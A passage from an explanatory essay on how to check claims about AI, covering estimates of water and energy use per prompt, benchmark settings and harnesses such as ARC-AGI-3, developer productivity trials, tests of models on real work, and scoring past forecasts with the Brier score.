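They do agree that the bottle figure is out of date. In his 2026 email to Sentient, Ren wrote that it depended on assumptions made in 2024, and that nobody should apply it to chatbots in general or to today's more efficient systems. He attributed the lower figures that EcoLogits now gives to better methods and newer data. He also said they were broadly consistent with Google's report that a typical text request to its Gemini chatbot used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. By Masley's account, Ren now puts an average prompt at about 15 millilitres of water including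 the power plant's use, and about 5 in the data centre alone. Even so, according to a summary in the Western States Water Council's *Data Centers*, a speaker at a webinar for federal and state agencies in May 2026 still gave the figure as one bottle per 100-word prompt.

### What a prompt uses now

Current estimates differ by more than ten times, partly because they cover different things.

| Estimate | Energy | Water | What it covers |
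|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2025, median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 0.26 ml | Water on site only |
| Sam Altman, 2025, "average" ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | 0.3 ml | Not explained |
| EcoLogits, 2025, very short reply | 1.83–6.95 Wh | – | Outside estimate |
| EcoLogits, 2026, one email by ChatGPT 5.5 | – | 6.11 ml | Outside estimate |
| Ren, 2026, average prompt | – | about 15 ml | On site and power plant |

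Companies can measure their own machines, but outsiders cannot check their figures. Altman did not say what an average query was. Google's study, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), is more detailed, but it compared its figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt, which leaves out water used by power plants, with earlier estimates that included it. PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information* reports that Ren objected. Adding the water needed to generate 0.24 Wh of electricity at the American average, about 0.75 millilitres, brings Google's figure to roughly 1 millilitre. The comparison was therefore unfair, but Google's prompts still use far less water than the earlier estimates. Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, also concludes that Google should have phrased this better but that its prompts use about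 a tenth of what Ren's paper estimated.

Even the highest estimate in the table is small next to the rest of a person's water use. In *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), Masley says it would take 200 to 1,000 prompts to raise an average person's water use and emissions by 1%. The water claim is easy to check. Willison (2025) quotes Masley's figure of 422 gallons a day, or about 1,600 litres, for the average American's water use, including the water used to produce food and goods. One percent of that is 16 litres, or a little over 1,000 prompts at Ren's 15 millilitres each.

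Masley also says that making a T-shirt uses as much water as 1.3 million prompts, but this assumes only about 2 millilitres a prompt. At Ren's figure, it would be nearer 180,000 prompts. Even so, someone worried about their own water use has more reason to think about T-shirts than about prompts.

But a typical text prompt is a poor guide to the newest uses of AI. *Energy Use of AI Inference* finds that energy use rises roughly in proportion to the length of the output, and takes about 300 tokens as the standard length. An agent that writes a thousand times as much while working on a piece of software could use around 300 Wh, and over a litre of water, counting the water used at the power plant. A bottle of water may therefore be about right for an afternoon of work by an agent, even though it is wrong for an email.

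Small amounts also add up. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) reports that people were sending ChatGPT-style tools more than 2.5 billion queries a day by July 2025. At 0.3 Wh each, that is 750 megawatt-hours a day, so answering ten days of queries used more electricity than training GPT-4 did, by one estimate.

### A small national share and a local shortage

ITIF, a technology policy think tank, finds in *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) that data centres account for less than 1% of American water consumption, even counting the power plants that supply them. That share is growing. Han and colleagues project that data centres will consume 60 to 110 billion gallons a year on site by 2030 if they need as much water per unit of computing as in 2024. That would be 4 to 7% of the water consumed by users of American public water systems. With steady efficiency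 gains, data centres could consume half as much.

But there is no "national reservoir", as Ren (2026) told legislators in Vermont in *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers*. A town has to supply its own data centre. Newton County in Georgia received a request for 6 million gallons a day, and a representative of its water authority answered, "We just don't have the water." New supplies are slow to arrive. One Indiana data centre may be unable to run at full capacity until 2031, when the 8 million gallons a day allotted to it should become available.

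Local demand for water varies widely between data centres. Cooley and Shimabuku, of the Pacific Institute, a water research organisation, compiled figures for 65 large ones. Average withdrawals ranged from 270 to 3.9 million gallons a day. The median was 121,000, nearly seven times that of a large office building, but a few heavy users raised the mean to 436,000. An opponent could quote the mean and a developer the median, and both would be accurate. Industry groups cite a study from Virginia to argue that most data centres use no more water than a large office building. That could also be true, because the study covers data centres of all sizes, whereas the 65 were all large and mostly run by Google and Microsoft.

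The danger also varies among dry regions. Masley cites an estimate that data centres in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, would use 905 million gallons in 2025. That is 0.12% of the county's water, compared with 3.8% for golf courses. In Nevada, the Desert Research Institute estimates that planned projects could consume between 5,021 and 37,343 acre-feet a year for cooling by 2033. The top of that range is about seven times the bottom, so the state could hardly use it to plan its water supply without knowing how each company intends to cool its buildings. Air cooling saves water on site but uses more electricity when hot weather is already straining the grid.

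Companies and governments have often withheld that information. WIRED reports that The Dalles, Oregon, fought the state's main newspaper for months in 2022 to keep Google's water use secret. Masley later used the city's figures to argue that Hao's ratio was too high. In Uruguay, a researcher had to sue the environment ministry to find out that Google planned to take two million gallons a day from the drinking water supply. Google later switched that project to waterless cooling and cut its size to a third.

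### Is the water issue fake?

Masley's best-known essay on the subject is titled "The AI Water Issue Is Fake". That is close to the truth for an individual deciding whether to use a chatbot. The corrections also refute the idea of a single building draining a city. Hao accepted them publicly, which is a good sign of how she argues.

The title overstates the case as a description of the whole subject. Masley says he has found nowhere in America where a data centre's normal operation has harmed access to water, which is real evidence against the more alarming stories. But his finding doesn't cover projects that a town turned away or a water authority could not supply, and it describes a smaller industry than the one companies are now building. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) reports that two-thirds of new data centre construction since 2022 has been in areas already under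 high water stress. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell, told WIRED that water is "not a nationwide crisis" in the near term but will be a big problem for AI data centres in places that are already short of it. The corrected Cerrillos figure fits that description. Even by Masley's estimate, the new data centre would have drawn as much water as some 17,000 people, in a long drought.

Some of the anger has little to do with how much water AI uses. WIRED suggests that people who happily buy burgers and T-shirts object to AI's water use because they do not think AI is worth it. Masley's comparisons cannot refute that value judgement. But people who hold it do not need the bottle-of-water figure, and they weaken their case by quoting it.

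The same checks work on most numbers in the AI dispute:

1. Find the original document, and note the unit, the date and exactly what somebody measured.
2. Divide the number by people and days until it is an amount you can picture.
3. Find out whether it is a maximum, a mean or a median, and whether it describes something that exists.
4. Look at the verb. For water, that means asking whether the source wrote "withdraw" or "consume".
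5. Make sure both sides of a comparison include the same things, such as power plants.
6. Compare the number with whatever could run short, which may be a local well in August and not a national total.
7. Look for a newer estimate or a correction, and for what the person who produced the number says about it now.
8. Check the arithmetic of whoever is doing the correcting.

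## Checking a claim about what AI can or cannot do

Test scores are numbers, so the checks that exposed the mistake in the Cerrillos figure work on them too. But "AI can't do that" can mean at least four things: that no AI of this kind could ever do it, that no AI can do it today, that AI does it too unreliably to trust, or that people who use AI for it end up no better off. People can easily defend one of these claims with evidence for another.

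### Four meanings of "cannot"

To show that something is impossible in principle, you need an argument that covers every system of the kind, including those nobody has built yet. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program, however well engineered, can work out for every possible program whether that program will eventually stop. People who call something impossible for language models seldom offer a proof like this. They usually point to mistakes that present models make and to the fact that the models work by predicting the next token.

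The claim that AI can't do something now is about the systems that exist on a particular date. One genuine success refutes it, along with the claim that AI can never do the task. Failures support the first claim, but less strongly than they seem to, because someone else may get the same model to succeed with a better setup.

A single success is weak evidence of reliability. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts can produce the same impressive demonstration as one that succeeds every time. Measuring reliability takes many attempts on typical tasks, probably more than most people would guess, because a system that fails one time in four still has about a 6% chance of passing ten tests in a row. Long tasks are especially hard to complete reliably. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time but never corrects a mistake will get through a thousand steps without error only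 about 37% of the time.

Whether AI is useful also depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, and a model gets it right half the time. If checking takes 10 minutes, and the person does the job by hand whenever the model fails, the job takes 40 minutes on average and the model is worth using. If checking takes 40 minutes, the average is 70 minutes, and working by hand from the start is faster. In general, AI saves time only if the checking time is less than the success rate multiplied by the time the job takes by hand. An unreliable model can therefore be very useful where mistakes are quick to spot. A model that succeeds nine times in ten would still waste time on this job if checking took 55 minutes.

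| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot do this in principle | An argument covering every system of the kind | One genuine success |
| AI cannot do this now | Failures by the best current models, properly set up | One genuine success |
| AI cannot do this reliably | A low success rate over many typical tasks | A high success rate over the same tasks |
| AI brings no benefit here | No gain when people work with it, compared with working without it | A gain in the same comparison |

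Advocates tend to go wrong by concluding from one striking result that a product is ready to use. Critics make the opposite mistake when they collect screenshots of errors and conclude that the model can't do the task at all. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political writer Yascha Mounk criticizes three kinds of press coverage as denial: articles that call AI incompetent, articles that call it a mere parrot, and articles that expect it to have little economic effect. But a person could accept everything Mounk says about what AI can do and still expect little economic effect, and he admits that the promised productivity gains had not yet appeared when he wrote.

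### Five questions about a test

Before accepting a success or failure as evidence, you need to know how the result was obtained. ARC-AGI-3, a test the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, shows how much this can matter. It consists of small puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who played the same games.

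The first things to check are which model took the test and when. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test of that name, reported in March that people could solve all its games and that leading AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize then listed 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and 99.95% for GPT-6 on 2 September. In November GPT-6.2 reached 100%. A critic who quoted the March figure as current in September would have been wrong by about 99 percentage points. But in October Inception's new model, Mercury 3 Preview, scored 0.17%, so "AI can solve these games" was true of some new models and false of others.

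The second thing to find out is which settings and tools the model had. Many models let the user choose how much intermediate text to generate before an answer, a setting that companies call reasoning effort. The software around the model, known as a *harness*, controls which tools it can use and how much of its earlier work it can see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the same model in two harnesses. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other, an adapter using OpenAI's own features, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows too long.

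| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

*GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, from ARC Prize.*

With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its own best score in the standard harness by 34 points. The highest-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. A comparison of two companies' models should use the same harness for both, but the best run is the better guide to whether AI can solve the games at all, since human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago.

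The news reports confused these purposes. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, though the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. In the standard harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

Settings also matter in ordinary use. Chatbots used to say confidently that "strawberry" has two Rs. Jon Minton, a data scientist, explains in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a talk to a humanist group in Edinburgh, that a model processes text as tokens rather than individual letters. If you asked the same model to write out its reasoning first, it spelled the word and counted three.

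The third question is who ran the test. In July, OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding that the harness caused GPT-5.6's poor score. The company reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize later found a similar gap with GPT-6 in its own tests, which makes OpenAI's explanation much easier to believe. Other figures deserve less trust. According to TNW, *Fortune* found that OpenAI changed five numbers in its GPT-6 announcement after publication, including Astra's "hallucination rate", which went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few points from run to run. That may well be true, but it is also a reason not to make much of a two-point lead.

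A fourth check is whether the task was in the training data, since a model trained on an exam may remember the answers. Researchers at Apple found a hint of this in results from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. People did better on the 2025 paper than on the 2024 one, which suggests that it was no harder, but models did worse. The 2024 questions had probably been online long enough to get into the models' training text. Testers can guard against this by writing new tasks and keeping them private, as ARC Prize does with some of its games.

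A model's failure may reflect the test as much as the model. GPT-5.6 had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, when it scored 7.8% on puzzle games, and OpenAI took the mismatch as a reason to look at the harness. The human side of a comparison needs checking too. People "can solve 100%" of the games, but OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public set. Flawed tests are not rare. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when the research group Epoch AI reviewed a batch of benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, graded three as flawed, and could not find enough information to judge four others.

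### "Language models cannot reason"

Bender published the "stochastic parrots" paper with Timnit Gebru and two colleagues in 2021. It makes an argument about meaning, and much of it is about the costs and harms of making language models bigger. ChatGPT was still more than a year away, and companies had not yet begun training models to work through a problem in writing before answering. A critic who cites the paper in 2026 as a finding about what models can do has skipped the first of the five questions.

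In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tried to test the newer "reasoning" models directly. They had doubts about exams like the AIME, so they used four puzzles that they could make steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In another, River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

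The team gave the models 25 attempts at each size and up to 64,000 tokens an attempt, and a program checked every move. The models handled small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi they began to fail at around eight disks. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, the models failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

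Critics of AI took this as proof that the models were just parrots, while defenders attacked the experiment. The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), points out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, and anyone can verify this. The Apple team had set those puzzles anyway and marked every attempt as a failure.

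Lawsen's other main argument is that some answers were too long for the models to write out. He estimates ten tokens per move, so a list of moves for twelve disks would fit into 64,000 tokens and one for thirteen would not. He admits that most models failed well before that, but thinks they were stopping early by choice, and quotes output that breaks off "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for fifteen disks, they nearly always got it right, though he could afford only a few trials. This is a standard programming exercise, so the models had very probably seen the answer. Lawsen also says that Claude Opus did most of the writing, and he had to correct the way an early draft counted tokens. These problems do not affect his point about the boat.

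Shojaee and colleagues responded in a revised version. They dropped the impossible crossings but described this as a refinement. They said their main findings stood because models mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves. They also showed that on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, long before any model could have run out of space. They answered the suggestion that models should be allowed to write a program by saying that a teacher who asks for an integration by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands it.

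Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that no answer could be too long, and the model still failed at around eight disks, which counts against Lawsen. On River Crossing, restricted to puzzles that have a solution, the model easily solved a hundred pairs with a boat for four. This is less impressive than it sounds, because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across in turn, repeating the same simple trip for a total of 197 crossings. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, which has very few solutions. But Gemini also had little trouble with a boat for two, the size on which most of Apple's models had failed.

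In 2025, critics had good evidence that some leading models could not reliably carry out a long, exact procedure by writing down every step. Many people would also make a mistake somewhere in a 255-move puzzle. The experiments did not show that language models cannot reason, since the same models solved the smaller puzzles.

The evidence from 2026 rules out any version of the stronger claim that predicts what a model will fail at. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games so that memory helps little. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra solved the games, using fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It invented a compact notation to keep track of objects, rules and plans. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and acknowledged that it had not. It did not claim that Astra was artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any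 skill a person can, and as efficiently. It had said when it launched the test that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and it noted that the games have fixed rules and set goals, unlike much of the real world.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes the checks even more clearly. Nobody had proved it before, so the proof cannot have been in the training data. A computer checked each step in the programming language Lean, so a generous marker could not have let a gap through, and according to Williams, independent verification followed within days. A mathematician worked on the proof with Claude, so it does not show what the model would have done alone, but a system that only repeated its training data would not have helped him. Someone can still insist that reasoning requires understanding, but that claim, like Bender's narrow sense of "parrot", is about meaning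 and not about which problems the model can solve.

We can learn almost nothing from the proof about how reliable the AI is. A computer checked the result, so the AI could have failed a thousand times along the way and wasted only time and electricity.

### "AI makes programmers faster"

This is a claim about benefit, so it calls for a comparison between people working with AI and without it. The best-known one is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had an average of five years' experience on the established open-source projects they maintained. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. If the developers had chosen, they would have used AI on the tasks that suited it, which would have biased the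 comparison. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

In one trial, developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still thought it had saved them 20%. On a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, they would have taken about 119 minutes with it and believed they had taken about 80.

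*AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026), a programmer's blog post, describes how people reacted to the trial that produced the 19% figure. Those who liked the result used it to mock the hype, and those who disliked it called the method garbage. The method was good, and critics of the hype were right that programmers' own impressions are poor evidence of time saved. This also undermines the surveys in which software companies ask customers how much faster they have become. But the critics went too far if they concluded that AI slows programmers down in general, because the trial covered only 16 people, who knew their code extremely well and used the tools of early 2025. The margin of error was also wide, from 2% to 39% more time with AI.

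METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. In both groups the margin of error included zero effect. In February 2026 METR (2026) announced that the data were too unreliable to measure the effect and that it would redesign the experiment. Some advocates reported an 18% boost anyway, which *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), another programmer's post, tries to correct.

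METR's study ran into trouble because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two.

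For example, suppose a developer has two ten-hour tasks, and AI would cut one to two hours and make no difference to the other. Across both tasks, AI saves 40% of the time. If the developer submits only the second task, the trial finds that AI saves nothing. METR therefore thinks its figures are probably too low. In a progress report that month, METR (2026) said that recent models do seem to speed developers up materially.

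That is probably right, but METR's first trial is a reason for some caution. The developers in it were also convinced that AI was saving them time, and they were wrong. People who refuse to work without AI expect to be faster with it or find the work more pleasant, but neither means they are faster. The second trial had other problems. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken, and some thought their code quality had changed. METR is considering giving everyone the same fixed tasks so that nobody can hold any back.

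An advocate can reasonably argue from METR's work that AI helps experienced programmers more than it did in early 2025, but the work does not supply a percentage to put in a sales brochure. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models are improving faster does not supply one either, because it measures the models' progress rather than how the models affect the time users spend on their work.

### "AI can replace professionals"

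An employer who replaces a worker with a program needs it to do the whole job to the required standard, usually without a colleague to fix its mistakes. Benchmarks are a poor guide to whether it can. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that test makers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, that many tests are designed to compare new models with old ones rather than with people, and that companies sometimes train models for the test.

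Epoch AI tried another approach, giving models 11 tasks from the work of its own staff, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find the relevant background and use the same sorts of tools as an employee. Epoch marked the results against the standard it expects of people. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

Epoch's November report on newer models, Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks, but on Epoch's own work Fable scored 17 points higher than Astra, which averaged 65%. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the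 main finding. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to check itself. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Anyone who says that AI can already replace researchers has to explain this result. A score of 65% does not mean that a model can do 65% of the job, because the missing part may be the judgement that makes the rest worth reading. But the test covered only 11 tasks at one small organisation, and the graders had an interest in whether AI can do their work. It also did not measure whether an employee would finish sooner by starting from a model's draft, which depends on how long the draft takes to check and fix. The models are also improving quickly. In an earlier attempt, Epoch's Anson Ho found that AI failed every task he gave it, and he forecast that this would no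 longer be true by the end of the decade.

Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Fable 5.2, calls this mixture of strengths and weaknesses "jagged". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he judges the model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but says it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He also notes that most jobs include a good deal of work that isn't done on a computer.

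A model could help prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fail to write a research article that Epoch would publish. The hypothesis is an exact statement, and a computer can check a proof of it. Nobody can write down in advance exactly what makes an article good, so a person has to read every draft to judge it. Programming lies between the two, because a test can show in seconds whether code runs, but it takes someone who knows the project to judge whether the code belongs there. Minton points out that the first big gains from AI came in work that a machine can check.

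Epoch tested whether the models' work was good enough to publish, not whether it was new, so a critic cannot cite its result to show that models only parrot their training data.

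## Scoring past predictions

Anson Ho's forecast that AI will stop failing all of his tasks by the end of the decade may well be right, but no test can confirm it today. Much of the dispute over AI is about dates like this one. Until those dates arrive, listeners can judge a forecast by little except the speaker's reasons and how the speaker's earlier forecasts turned out.

From 2011 to 2015, the American intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored a forecasting tournament. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, the tournament showed that keeping score identifies people who forecast much better than the rest. The best of them are called superforecasters. But most of the famous forecasts about AI come from people nobody has scored, and many are too vague to score.

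### Writing a forecast that can turn out wrong

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind who was then running a chatbot company, wrote that language models' hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". This forecast is better than most because it has a date. But "by 2025" could mean the beginning or the end of that year, and "largely eliminated" could mean reduced to a tenth of the old rate or too rare for anyone to notice. Suleyman also didn't say how sure he was.

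To be checkable, a forecast like this needs an event, a date, a probability and a source that will decide the outcome. Suleyman could have written that he thought it 80% likely that, by 31 December 2025, the best public chatbot would give false answers to fewer than 1% of the questions in a particular test, according to a particular outside group. Anyone who disagreed could then have given their own probability for the same event.

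People most often forget to name the source that will settle a prediction. "Artificial general intelligence by 2030" can't be scored until somebody decides whether a given system counts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which one question avoided this problem by asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that such a system exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A source can also disappear. A survey of predictions for 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerously persuasive its models were. OpenAI dropped the category that April, so nobody could score the answers.

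Suleyman's prediction was wrong in any sense an ordinary user would recognise. In September 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) still put not making things up first among the abilities machines lack. OpenAI was by then reporting a hallucination rate of a few percent for GPT-6 Astra, which a defender could cite, but this was nine months after the latest deadline Suleyman could have meant, and OpenAI was evaluating its own model.

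### The Brier score

The usual way to score a yes-or-no forecast goes back to the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast that was certain and wrong scores 1. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their scores.

In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems did so in July 2025. The superforecasters therefore score (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, which is close to the worst possible score of 1. Experts gave an 8.6% chance and score 0.84. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would score 0.25 whether or not the AI systems succeeded. If the systems had failed, the superforecasters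 would have scored 0.0005.

Squaring the error rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a forecaster who knows this says 100% to sound more decisive. She will score 1 three times in ten, so her average will be 0.30. If she says 70%, her average will be 0.21. In general, if the true chance is *p* and she says *q*, her expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term is due to luck and she can't change it, but the first is zero only when she says *p*.

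### What one olympiad can show

The olympiad result doesn't prove that the superforecasters were badly calibrated. If you correctly give many events a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 of them will happen, and your forecast for that one will look wrong. The gold medal was 3.7 times as probable on the experts' figure as on the superforecasters', so it is still some evidence in the experts' favour, but this likelihood ratio is smaller than that of a single favourable customer trial in the earlier accounting example. People also keep quoting this question rather than the others because the answer was such a surprise.

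To judge calibration, you need many forecasts at each level of confidence, because small samples are very noisy. If a perfectly calibrated person makes ten forecasts at 70%, exactly seven will come true only about 27% of the time, and four or fewer will come true about 5% of the time. Even with a hundred such forecasts, anywhere from 61 to 79 coming true is unremarkable.

In summer 2026, on the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by an average of 0.26 points a question. Wilson (2026) explains in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that this lead was tiny compared with how much the gap varied from question to question. If the two teams had been equally good, luck would have produced a gap at least that big about 93% of the time. A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points, which luck could not plausibly explain.

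A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still tell people little. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, one who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet. Her average Brier score is 0.21. A colleague who says 90% on a quarter of the mornings and 10% on the rest, and is calibrated at both levels, gets a better score of 0.09.

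### The 2022 tournament

The olympiad question came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology, and they forecast on 172 questions, arguing with each other as they went. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of them. Four were about what AI could do:

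| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If you treat all four as yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters average a Brier score of about 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Both groups would have done far better by answering 50% every time. But anyone who misjudged how fast language models would improve was bound to miss all four, so the misses are closer to one mistake than four.

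Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. They were too hopeful about green energy, so they weren't simply timid about technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

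Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions favored these rules because they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

The institute had hoped to learn whose views on human extinction deserve the most trust, but it found no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks. The tournament therefore does not support the argument that superforecasters are wrong to be calm about extinction because they failed to predict the olympiad result, or the optimist's argument that their general skill makes them right.

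Other contests also found that forecasters underestimated AI progress. From 2021 to 2023 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt had several groups forecast AI benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters underestimated progress the most and were still doing so in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. The Metaculus crowd was among the best calibrated. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in 2023, looked back at what 352 AI researchers had predicted about 32 milestones some six years earlier and judged them "just right" overall. So experts don't always underestimate AI, though they clearly have since about 2021.

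### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which the group AI Digest asked 421 people what would happen in 2025. The respondents were mostly young AI professionals, who could be expected to overestimate AI more than most people. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction.

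| End of 2025 | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software fixes | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
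| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey's respondents predicted benchmark scores well, though they had some help with FrontierMath because OpenAI's o3 reached 24% while the survey was still open. Their revenue forecasts were much too low, and Epoch looked into whether the question had misled them. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, and the right one was about $6.4 billion. But most respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew nearly fivefold. Even from the right starting figure, tripling would have brought it to only $19 billion.

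The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to show much. Across the whole survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later.

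### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared the forecasts of superforecasters, the public, AI experts and company leaders with what had happened over the previous eighteen months (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so the result favours his own view, though he also scored himself.

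In August 2025, as a member of a Forecasting Research Institute panel, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. These predictions were bolder than most of the panel's, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% a year before that. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

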